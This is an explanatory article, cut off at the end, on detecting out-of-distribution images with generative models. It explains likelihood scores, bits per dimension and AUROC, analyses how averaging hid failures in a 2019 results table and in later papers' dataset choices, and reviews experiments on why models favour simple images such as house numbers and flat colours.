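# Out-of-distribution detection with generative image models: what AUROC on SVHN, Textures and constant images shows

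## How the test works: models, datasets and AUROC

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a machine learning system comes from a different source than the system's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). An image classifier that has learned ten classes will place any picture in one of the ten, often with high confidence, even if the picture belongs to none of them. Engineers therefore want a separate check that flags unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) dates interest in such outliers to 1969 and lists several research fields that have worked on much the same problem with little attention to one another's work.

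Generative models offer one such check. A generative model represents the distribution of its training data, so it can be used to draw new samples. Most kinds can also compute how probable a given image is under the model, which seems a natural measure of familiarity. This measure requires neither class labels nor examples of OOD images. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard this as a practical advantage, since a detector trained on particular OOD examples can overfit to them and fail on others.

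Researchers usually test the idea by training a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then check how well the score the model gives each image separates unseen CIFAR-10 photographs from other kinds of pictures. A statistic called AUROC measures this separation.

### Rejecting inputs of low density

Christopher Bishop made the original proposal in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He was concerned with industrial applications, where it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. He identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error. He described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and tried it on a system that monitors oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

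Morningstar and colleagues describe the decision rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. One fits a density model to the training inputs, picks a cut-off, and rejects every new input whose log-likelihood falls below it. A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), illustrates the rule with a density model of car and truck pictures. The density is high around the cars and trucks and low around a picture of a deer, so a threshold separates the deer from the vehicles.

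It is easy to confuse this rule with the more familiar practice of rejecting doubtful classifications. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes that practice too, under the name "reject option": if the largest class probability is below a threshold, the system declines to classify and passes the case to a human expert. This catches inputs that lie between known classes. It does not reliably catch inputs that lie far from all of them, and Bayes' theorem shows why:

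P(class | x) = p(x | class) · P(class) / p(x)

The density p(x) is in the denominator only to make the class probabilities sum to one. Dividing by it removes information about how rare the image is, so an image that is extremely rare under every class can still get a probability of 0.99 for one of them. Bishop's 1994 proposal uses p(x) itself.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind the proposal, which is that OOD inputs should get a low likelihood if the model approximates the true density well enough. According to Morningstar and colleagues, Bishop trained a model on four classes and detected data from a fifth, with only 16 numbers describing each input. They suspect that the success was a coincidence or was partly due to the low dimension. On images the size of CIFAR-10's, which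 consist of 3,072 numbers each, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found models that assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to their own training data.

### Log-likelihood and bits per dimension

A 32 × 32 pixel image has three colour values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255, which gives 3,072 values in total. A generative model assigns a probability, p(x), to the whole list of values, x. For most images p(x) is far too small to handle directly, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood. A higher log-likelihood means the image is more probable under the model.

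For many models p(x) is a density. Nalisnick and colleagues stress that the density at a single point is not a probability and must be integrated over a region to give one. Stored images take only whole-number values, so a flexible density model could inflate its likelihood by placing narrow spikes on those values. The standard remedy is to add a little random noise to each colour value during training. The average log-density of the noisy copies is then a lower bound on the log of the integral over a small region around the image, which brings the model's output closer to a probability. Nalisnick and colleagues trained all their models this way, and they call the result "log-likelihood" even when the image comes from a dataset the model was not trained on.

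Papers often report the same quantity as bits per dimension (BPD):

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

Here D is the number of colour values, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and p(x) is the density on the 0–255 scale. If pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 8 must be added to the result. A lower BPD means the image is more likely under the model. BPD is also the average number of bits needed to store one colour value with an ideal compression code built from the model. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per value. The flow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 BPD on the test images, or about 10,640 bits per image against 24,576 uncompressed.

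A small difference in BPD corresponds to a very large ratio of densities. A gap of 0.1 BPD amounts to 307 bits over the whole image, so the image with the lower BPD has more than 10⁹² times the density of the other. All the images in the test have the same D, so ranking them by BPD gives the reverse of ranking them by log-likelihood.

Training maximises the average log-likelihood of the training images. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The average includes no other images, so the density the model assigns to them depends on its architecture and on the requirement that the total probability equal one.

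### How each kind of model yields a score

A detection score is a single number used to rank inputs from in-distribution to out-of-distribution. Below, a higher score always means the input is more in-distribution. The main families of generative model compute this score differently.

Autoregressive models treat an image as a sequence of pixels and predict each pixel from the ones before it. PixelCNN++, the one that appears most often in these comparisons, gives a probability to each possible colour value at each step. The image's exact log-likelihood is the sum of the logs of the probabilities given to its actual colour values.

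Normalizing flows, of which Glow is the standard example, pass the image through an invertible function f that turns it into a vector z of the same length. The density of z is simple, usually a standard Gaussian, and a change of variables gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, with z = f(x)

The last term, the volume element, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. In general, such a determinant would take a lot of computation. Flows avoid this by using layers that copy one half of the vector unchanged and use it to scale and shift the other half, so the log-determinant of each layer is just a sum of log scale factors. The resulting likelihood is exact, which is why Nalisnick and colleagues concentrated their analysis on flows.

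A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps an image to a distribution over a short latent code and a decoder that maps codes back to images. Computing the exact likelihood would require an integral over all codes, so VAEs normally supply a lower bound. This bound is the average log-probability of the image given codes from the encoder, minus a penalty for how far the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed prior. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) contrasts it with the tractable likelihood of flows, and with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images but no tractable likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out for that reason. GAN-based detectors usually measure instead how closely the generator can reproduce the input, assuming that familiar images are easy to reproduce and unfamiliar ones are not.

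An energy-based model (EBM) is a network that maps an image to one number, its energy E(x). The density follows from the energy:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z, the partition function, is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of this kind. In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) train without it by lowering the energy of training images and raising the energy of images sampled from the model. They start each sample from a stored earlier sample 95% of the time and from noise otherwise, then take many small steps towards lower energy, adding a little random noise at each step. The detection score is −E(x).

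Diffusion models learn to estimate the noise that has been added to images at many different levels. This amounts to learning the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, which the literature also calls the "score", though it is different from a detection score. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), the main advantage of these models is that this gradient alone specifies the distribution, which leaves more freedom in the choice of architecture than flows or autoregressive models do. Detection can use the model's log-likelihood, either as a bound or computed by solving a differential equation numerically. It can also use the error the network makes when it removes noise from the image, as *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does in one of its comparisons. The result then also depends on the noise level, and the comparison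 covers three settings.

### The datasets

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, already 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The model trains on 50,000 of them, and the other 10,000 serve as the ID images in the test. These need to be unseen because a model can fit its training images slightly better than new ones from the same source, and a detector that merely flagged images outside the training set would be useless. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, for example, averaged 3.386 BPD on training images and 3.464 on test images.

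Du and Mordatch test five kinds of OOD image against CIFAR-10. They chose each set for a particular purpose, which they explain in an earlier workshop paper, *Implicit Generation and Generalization with Energy-Based Models*.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits from street-level photographs of buildings. The images in the cropped version are in colour and 32 × 32 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 model can take them without alteration. Parts of neighbouring digits often show at the edges, but most of each image is a blurred digit on a fairly plain background. Du and Mordatch included SVHN for comparison with previous work.

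Textures is the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 5,640 photographs of surfaces and patterns in 47 categories such as banded, dotted and woven. It is meant to test whether a model has merely memorised textures. The originals are hundreds of pixels wide and high, so they must be shrunk or cropped to 32 × 32 before a CIFAR-10 model can score them. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and removes much of the fine grain, whereas cropping keeps the grain but loses the larger pattern. Two papers that both report a figure for Textures may therefore have tested their models on quite different images.

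The other three sets are synthetic. In a constant image, every pixel has the same randomly chosen colour. The 2019 table lists these images as "Constant Uniform", and they test for memorisation of smoothness. In uniform noise, each of the 3,072 values is chosen independently and at random from the full range. Du and Mordatch call it a sanity test, since a model that assigned noise as high a probability as photographs would have learned very little. The last set, "CIFAR10 Interpolation", mixes two different CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel, so a ship may show through a horse. The local colours and edges stay close to those of real CIFAR-10 images, but the scene makes no sense. Du and Mordatch meant this set to test for memorisation of low-level image statistics.

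Other papers add natural photographs. CIFAR-100 has the same format and size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes of 600 images each, none of which overlap with CIFAR-10's classes. It is the standard example of near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data. Its pictures of wolves or buses, for example, differ from CIFAR-10 images only in their subject. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers crop and shrink to 32 × 32. *EigenScore* (2025) lists CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CelebA as the standard benchmarks for diffusion models and adds TinyImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, for near-OOD tests.

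SVHN and noise are far-OOD, meaning they barely resemble the training data. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, it counts CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD, and SVHN, Textures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Places365 (scene photographs) as far-OOD.

### AUROC

Once the model has scored the CIFAR-10 test images and the images of one OOD dataset, there are two lists of numbers to compare. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) follows the same protocol today, with the test split of the training dataset on one side and the test split of another dataset on the other. The AUROC is the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image, with ties counting half:

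AUROC = P(s(ID) > s(OOD)) + ½ · P(s(ID) = s(OOD))

Suppose three ID images score 5, 4 and 2, and two OOD images score 3 and 1. There are six pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images with scores 5 and 4 score higher than both OOD images, which accounts for four pairs. The ID image with score 2 scores higher than only the OOD image with score 1, which adds a fifth. The ID image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

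AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and calculating that area gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as the threshold is lowered, with every image that scores above the threshold accepted. In the example, the threshold starts above 5 and passes the ID images at 5 and 4 first, so two thirds of the ID images are accepted before any OOD image. It then passes the OOD image at 3, the last ID image at 2 and the OOD image at 1. The curve therefore has height 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the second half, which gives an area of 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

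Reversing the sign of every score puts the correctly ordered pairs in the wrong order and vice versa, so the AUROC becomes 1/6, or 0.17. In general, this reversal turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a.

Low AUROC values are easy to misread because the value that means "no information" is 0.5, not 0. A model that gives every image the same score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. An AUROC of 0.0 means that every OOD image scored above every ID image, so the score separates the two sets perfectly but in the wrong direction. Published values can fall well below 0.5. For log-likelihood with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, *The Signal in the Noise* reports 0.105, which means the CIFAR-10 image has the higher likelihood in about one in ten random pairs. With CelebA as OOD, the AUROC for log-likelihood is 0.496, which is close to chance.

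Flipping the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.0 into 1.0, which works for a single known OOD dataset. But a detector's direction has to be fixed before it receives unfamiliar inputs, and the flip applies to every input. Any dataset that the original score separated perfectly in the right direction would drop from 1.0 to 0.0.

Du and Mordatch took the use of AUROC from a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel on classifiers. It suits energy-based models particularly well, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The log-likelihood of an EBM is

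log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

and log Z is the same for every image. In a comparison of image a with image b it cancels:

log p(a) − log p(b) = E(b) − E(a)

Image a is therefore the more likely of the two exactly when its energy is lower, whatever the value of Z. This helped Du and Mordatch, whose workshop paper reports that they found Z difficult to estimate because the sampling method they tried took too long to explore the model's distribution. The raw energies are close to meaningless on their own. The unconditional model's energies averaged −0.0017 on training images and 0.0015 on test images, with standard deviations of about 0.02. Du and Mordatch took the closeness of the two averages as a sign that the model had not overfitted. AUROC can be computed from the energies alone, whereas comparing the model with Glow or PixelCNN++ in bits per dimension would have required Z or a good estimate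 of it.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if we add a constant to all of them, double them or exponentiate them. It therefore does not measure calibration, which is whether a score matches the actual probability that the input is unfamiliar. A log-likelihood of −7,000, for example, is not such a probability, even when the AUROC is high.

AUROC also doesn't supply the threshold that Bishop's rule requires, so anyone using the detector has to choose one separately. Morningstar and colleagues decide how many ID validation images they are willing to discard and use the corresponding score as the threshold. In the small example, a threshold of 3.5 rejects both OOD images but also one of the three ID images, while a threshold of 1.5 accepts all three ID images but also one of the two OOD images. The AUROC is 0.83 in either case, and which threshold is better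 depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

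## The 2019 results table and what its average hides

Du and Mordatch introduced the averaged test in their 2019 paper, in a short section on what they call out-of-distribution generalisation. They compared three models trained on CIFAR-10: the autoregressive model PixelCNN++, the flow model Glow, and the unconditional version of their own EBM, which is trained without class labels. For each model, they ranked the CIFAR-10 test images against each of five OOD sets by relative log-likelihood, then took the unweighted mean of the five AUROCs.

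| OOD dataset | PixelCNN++ | Glow | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Constant images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Uniform noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Du and Mordatch conclude from the last row that EBMs perform "significantly better" than the other two kinds of model. They can't mean statistical significance, because each cell holds a single number with no error bar. They do give standard deviations over ten runs for a different experiment in the same paper, on learning new classes one after another.

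The EBM has 5 million parameters and took 48 GPU hours to train. PixelCNN++ has 160 million parameters and Glow has 115 million, and each took 1,300 GPU hours. The EBM's lead therefore doesn't come from greater size or longer training. But the models differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of using an energy function.

### The caption and the rows

The table's caption reads, "Only our model gets better than chance classification." This is true of the averages, since only the EBM's is above 0.5, but not of the individual datasets. PixelCNN++ and Glow each beat chance on two datasets, noise and interpolated images. The EBM beats chance on those two and on SVHN, but falls below 0.5 on Textures and constant images.

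The EBM's two failures differ in size. Its AUROC of 0.48 on Textures means that its likelihood is almost useless for telling texture photographs from CIFAR-10 photographs. If the test used every CIFAR-10 test image and every texture photograph, the sampling error would be about 0.005, so this trained model probably does score slightly below chance. Another training run of the same model could easily score slightly above chance.

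The 0.30 on constant images is a much clearer failure. In 70% of random pairs, the EBM gives a higher likelihood to a single flat colour than to a real photograph from the distribution it was trained on. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Du and Mordatch say their models have "no spurious modes", meaning no regions of high probability away from the data. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they note that the most likely images under such models are often heavily saturated and made up of texture, and that the EBM's own samples become more saturated when sampling runs for a long time.

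Du and Mordatch offer two reasons for the EBM's lead. First, training raises the energy of images sampled from the model itself, which should remove regions that wrongly have low energy. Second, an EBM can take the whole image into account when it assigns a probability. PixelCNN++ predicts pixels one after another, which they say makes global coherence difficult. Glow has to deform one connected distribution to cover separate clusters of images, so it leaves some density in the regions that connect them.

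The interpolated images are a natural test of the second reason, because they can be recognized only from the scene as a whole. Glow scores lowest on them, as expected. But PixelCNN++ scores 0.71 and the EBM 0.70, and we would expect the EBM to score higher than PixelCNN++ if it were better at judging whole scenes. The EBM's advantage over PixelCNN++ comes entirely from SVHN, Textures and constant images.

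### Taking the average apart

The calculations in this part start from the rounded figures in the table. Du and Mordatch did not make them.

The EBM's five scores add up to 3.11 and those of PixelCNN++ to 2.36, a gap of 0.75, so the EBM's average is 0.15 higher. The EBM leads by 0.31 on SVHN, 0.30 on constant images and 0.15 on Textures. The two models tie on noise, and PixelCNN++ leads by 0.01 on interpolation. Constant images therefore account for 40% of the EBM's overall lead over PixelCNN++. The EBM's total is 1.01 higher than Glow's, and constant images account for 30% of that gap.

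So a large part of the EBM's lead comes from a dataset on which it does worse than chance, because the other two models do even worse there. An improvement from 0.0 to 0.30 raises the mean as much as an improvement from 0.70 to 1.0, but a detector at 1.0 ranks every pair correctly, while one at 0.30 still ranks most pairs incorrectly. A detector that gave every image a random score could not recognise even noise, but it would get 0.5 on each dataset, and its average of 0.50 would beat both PixelCNN++ and Glow.

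All three models separate noise perfectly from the in-distribution images, so including it raises every average towards 1 without changing the models' order. The next table gives the averages with noise, constant images or both left out.

| Datasets in the average | PixelCNN++ | Glow | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Without noise | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Without constant images | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
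| Without either | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The EBM comes first in every row, so its lead does not depend on either synthetic set, but the caption's claim about chance does. Without constant images, all three models are better than chance on average, and the caption would be false. Without noise, the EBM is only just above chance. Whether a model beats chance on average depends heavily on how many easy and how many impossible datasets the average includes.

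The average equals the AUROC of CIFAR-10 against a pool of OOD images in which each of the five sets makes up a fifth, because a random image from that pool is equally likely to come from each set. An average of 0.62 thus describes performance on a mixture in which a fifth of the OOD images are a flat colour and another fifth are pure noise. Du and Mordatch don't argue that a detector would meet such a mixture in use. They picked each set to probe a separate weakness, and the mean combines those results into one number.

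Reversing the sign of Glow's score changes its AUROCs to 0.76 on SVHN, 0.73 on Textures, 1.0 on constant images, 0.0 on noise and 0.41 on interpolation. The average rises from 0.42 to 0.58, close to the EBM's 0.62. Without noise, the reversed score averages 0.73 against the EBM's 0.53. The reversed score would not make a usable detector, since it fails completely on noise, but it shows that Glow's original average is 0.42 because very strong separations in opposite directions largely cancel out, not because the score carries little information.

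If we choose for each dataset whether high or low likelihood marks an image as out-of-distribution, whichever works better, PixelCNN++ averages 0.81, Glow 0.82 and the EBM 0.71. This isn't a usable detector, because it requires knowing in advance which dataset an image comes from, but it does show that the EBM's likelihoods separate these image sets less sharply than the other two models' likelihoods do. Part of the EBM's higher average in the table comes from being less wrong on SVHN, Textures and constant images, though of these three it beats chance only on SVHN.

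### How later papers reused the table

Researchers working on new EBMs adopted the test as a benchmark but changed the list of datasets almost every time. They usually called the 2019 model IGEBM or EBM-IG.

The first change came within the year, when *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) presented JEM, a classifier whose outputs also define an energy. The paper's main table keeps SVHN and interpolation, adds CIFAR-100 and CelebA, and leaves out Textures. Results for constant images and noise appear only in an appendix. The comparison also drops the PixelCNN++ model.

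The new columns add ordinary photographs of other subjects; none of the five sets in the 2019 table consists of these. On CelebA, the 2019 EBM gets an AUROC of 0.70 and Glow gets 0.57. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are near-OOD, the EBM loses this advantage, with 0.50 against Glow's 0.55. Its likelihood therefore separates CIFAR-100 images from in-distribution images no better than chance.

Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, returned to the test with a new EBM. The team included both authors of the 2019 paper. They kept SVHN, Textures and interpolation, dropped constant images and noise, added CIFAR-100, and printed a new average over the four. PixelCNN++ gets 0.50 on this average, Glow 0.39, the 2019 EBM 0.57 and the new model 0.82. (The four printed scores of the 2019 EBM actually average 0.58; the difference may be due to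 rounding.)

The choice of datasets strongly affects the averages. PixelCNN++ and the 2019 EBM have the same scores in both papers on the three shared datasets, but the EBM's average lead falls from 0.15 to 0.08. This is because CIFAR-100, where the EBM is 0.13 behind, replaced constant images, where it was 0.30 ahead. The change also raises PixelCNN++'s average from below chance to exactly chance. Without constant images, readers cannot tell whether the 2021 model improved on the dataset where the 2019 EBM did worst.

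*How to Construct Energy for Images?* (Zeng, 2023) uses the same four datasets as Grathwohl and colleagues but compares only with models more recent than PixelCNN++ and Glow. Its scores for the 2019 EBM and JEM match Grathwohl and colleagues' scores on all four datasets. Zeng scores his own model by what he calls its "texture energy", the error it makes when removing a small amount of noise, which he uses in place of the log-likelihood.

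*Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023), which introduces a model called CDRL, trimmed the results table the most. The table in its main text covers only interpolation, CIFAR-100 and CelebA as OOD sets. CDRL has the best score on interpolation and CelebA and the second best on CIFAR-100. A longer table in the appendix includes SVHN and Textures, where CDRL gets 0.82 and 0.65 and several other EBMs do better on both.

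The choice of datasets changes which model looks best. CLEL, another EBM from 2023, has a full set of scores in the appendix table. CDRL leads on the three datasets in the main text, averaging 0.79 to CLEL's 0.74, but CLEL leads on all five, averaging 0.83 to CDRL's 0.77. The paper doesn't print these averages, though it does refer readers to the longer table.

None of these four papers includes constant images or noise in its main table. Leaving out noise loses little information, because a dataset that every model separates perfectly cannot help to compare them. CIFAR-100 and CelebA are also more realistic inputs for a detector than flat colours are. But constant images were the only set on which all three models in the 2019 table clearly failed, and removing them made the published results look better even though no model had changed.

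### Glow's score on interpolated images

The 2019 table gives Glow a score of 0.59 on interpolated images, but later papers give 0.51. The 0.59 is not a simple misprint, because it produces the printed average of 0.42, whereas 0.51 would produce 0.40. Comparing Glow's scores across the papers suggests where the 0.51 came from. A dash means that a table has no score for that dataset.

| Source of the Glow scores | SVHN | Textures | Interpolation | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
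|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Mordatch, 2019 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, 2019 (main table) | 0.05 | – | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.55 | – |
| *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood*, 2023 (appendix) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Grathwohl and colleagues evidently tested a different trained copy of Glow, because theirs scores 0.05 on SVHN and the earlier one scored 0.24. The 2021 scores match the earlier copy on SVHN and Textures and Grathwohl's copy on interpolation and CIFAR-100. Du and colleagues do not explain this, but their table probably combines scores from both copies, judging by the matching numbers, and the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. The 2023 table has the same mixture, plus the CelebA score from Grathwohl's copy.

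If so, the "Glow" scores in the later tables come from more than one trained model. Replacing 0.51 with 0.59 would raise the 2021 average only from 0.39 to 0.41, and Glow would still come last. The two SVHN scores matter more because they differ by 0.19, even though they come from two copies of the same kind of model, both trained on CIFAR-10. The 2019 table has one trained copy of each model, so differences of that size between its columns could partly reflect the particular copy tested.

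### Two sets of scores for the 2021 model

The second discrepancy is larger. Du and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.91 on SVHN, 0.88 on Textures and 0.83 on CIFAR-100 for their own model. Yoon and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on another EBM, report 0.78, 0.73 and 0.53 for the same model. The appendix of *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* lists both sets of scores without explanation, with the lower ones in brackets. For CIFAR-100, the paper's main table gives only the higher score.

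Differences in shrinking or cropping could explain some of the gap on Textures, but they are a less likely cause for SVHN and CIFAR-100, whose images need neither. Yet the gap on CIFAR-100 is the widest of the three, at 0.30. Yoon and colleagues may have used other saved weights, retrained the model or scaled the pixel values differently. Neither CIFAR-100 score is implausible, since the other EBMs trained without labels in the same appendix table range from 0.44 to 0.78.

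The apparent progress since 2019 depends heavily on the choice between the two sets of scores. With the lower scores and the original 0.65 on interpolation, the 2021 model's average drops from 0.82 to 0.67. Its lead over the 2019 EBM shrinks from 0.24 to about 0.10, and its average is close to JEM's 0.65 on the same four datasets.

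## Controlled experiments on which images models find likely

In the 2019 table, PixelCNN++ and Glow assign higher likelihoods to house numbers and flat colours than to photographs like those they were trained on. The table can't show which property of the images is responsible, because SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in subject, background, sharpness and colour all at once. Several groups have tried to identify it by varying the images, the architecture or the training data separately.

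### House numbers and grey squares

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues measured the size of the effect using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The model gave the following averages in BPD (lower means more likely).

| Images | Average BPD |
|---|---|
| Random inputs | 15.773 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN test images | 2.389 |
| Constant image with every value at 128 (mid-grey) | 0.589 |

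The likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image, and the gap between CIFAR-10 and the grey square is about 8,800 bits. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods is higher than that of CIFAR-10, so the SVHN result isn't caused by a few odd images. This gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have removed it.

PixelCNN and VAE models trained on CIFAR-10 also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. The same happened with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing pictures, gave MNIST digits the higher likelihood, averaging 1.833 BPD on them and 2.958 on new clothing pictures. Glow models trained on CelebA or on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than images from the dataset they were trained on.

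Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow on SVHN and found that it gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images. SVHN therefore gets the higher likelihood whichever of the two datasets Glow is trained on, which rules out the explanation that these models simply assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data. The SVHN-trained model averaged 2.057 BPD on SVHN test images, only 0.33 lower than the CIFAR-10-trained model. Most of what makes SVHN likely under Glow therefore has little to do with training on house numbers.

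Glow's log-likelihood has two terms, the latent density and the volume element. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as detection requires, but the volume element was higher and outweighed it. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a Glow whose coupling layers could only shift values, not scale them, which makes the volume element the same for every image. SVHN still got the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference.

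They also raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving every pixel value closer to mid-grey. This fitted their explanation, which is based on the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values, but a noise test from 2026 counts against that explanation.

### Making images simpler step by step

Serrà and colleagues, in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, extended the comparison to twelve datasets. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 tended to assign higher likelihoods to plain images than to busy ones. The average log-likelihood per colour value was −0.25 for constant images, −0.55 for MNIST, −1.19 for SVHN, −2.21 for CIFAR-10 test images, −2.42 for CelebA, −2.51 for traffic signs and −8.22 for uniform noise.

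To vary the complexity of images, Serrà and colleagues started with uniform noise and averaged the pixels in blocks of 2 × 2, then 4 × 4, and so on up to 32 × 32. They enlarged each result back to full size, so the blocks became visible squares and the last image was a single colour. Glow's log-likelihood rose at every step, and PixelCNN++ gave similar results. Since only the block size had changed, the researchers inferred that complexity plays a major part in the likelihood.

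That inference is somewhat premature, because averaging noise also lowers contrast. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 74 on the 0–255 scale, and averaging 1,024 independent values reduces this to about 2.3. The final image is therefore always close to mid-grey, the colour to which Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow had assigned 0.589 BPD. The likelihood could have risen because the images became simpler, greyer, or both.

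Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, repeated the pooling experiment and added a second series made from CIFAR-10 photographs, some simplified by pooling and others made more complex with noise. The second series is a fairer test because neighbouring pixels in a photograph already resemble each other, so averaging them removes less contrast. They tested five kinds of flow, including Glow and its constant-volume version. All five mapped simpler images to denser parts of the latent space in both series. In the three flows whose volume element can vary, simpler images also had a larger volume element, so both parts of the likelihood rose.

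### Compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues measured how plain an image is by compressing it losslessly and dividing the size of the compressed file by the number of colour values. The compressed size gives an upper bound on the image's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the image. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line sloping downwards. These figures pool all the datasets, and constant images and noise lie so far out at either end that they would produce a strong correlation almost by themselves.

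Serrà and colleagues suggest that file size would detect OOD images about as well as likelihood does. Their AUROCs for PNG file size and for the likelihood of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 support this for only some datasets. In the file-size column, smaller files count as more in-distribution.

| OOD dataset | PNG file size | PixelCNN++ likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Constant images | 0.000 | 0.006 |
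| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.526 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.624 |
| Traffic signs | 0.357 | 0.599 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On constant images, SVHN and noise, training a large generative model gave almost no improvement over measuring PNG file size. But photographs of faces and traffic signs tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 images, and PixelCNN++ still gave them lower likelihoods on the whole, so the model had learned something about CIFAR-10 that PNG compression doesn't capture. The comparison uses CIFAR-10 training images as the ID set, which could favour the model, but the effect is small because CIFAR-10 test images, treated as OOD, got an AUROC of only 0.506.

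In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and found images whose likelihood was unrelated to their file size. Constant images of every colour compress to practically the same size, yet their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to nearly 0 depending on the colour. Images made of a repeating sequence of colours varied about a hundredfold in compressed size, while their likelihoods hardly changed.

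For comparison, Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow averaged about −10,600 bits on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the least likely flat colours probably rank below ordinary photographs. Such colours must be rare among random ones, because in Serrà and colleagues' test a CIFAR-10 photograph had a higher likelihood than a randomly coloured constant image in only 0.6% of pairs. Still, "simple" cannot just mean "compresses well", and the AUROC on a test set of constant images could change considerably with the choice of colours.

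### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside flows for the source of the preference. In each coupling layer, a mask hides the pixels to be shifted and scaled. A small network computes a shift t and a scale s for each hidden value x from the visible pixels, and the layer replaces x with

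y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The s values add to the log-likelihood, so training favors large scales. But a large scale also magnifies y, and the Gaussian density at the end of the flow is low for large values. A large scale therefore increases the likelihood only if x + t is close to zero, which means −t must predict the hidden pixel well. An image thus gets a high likelihood when the layers can predict its hidden pixels from its visible ones.

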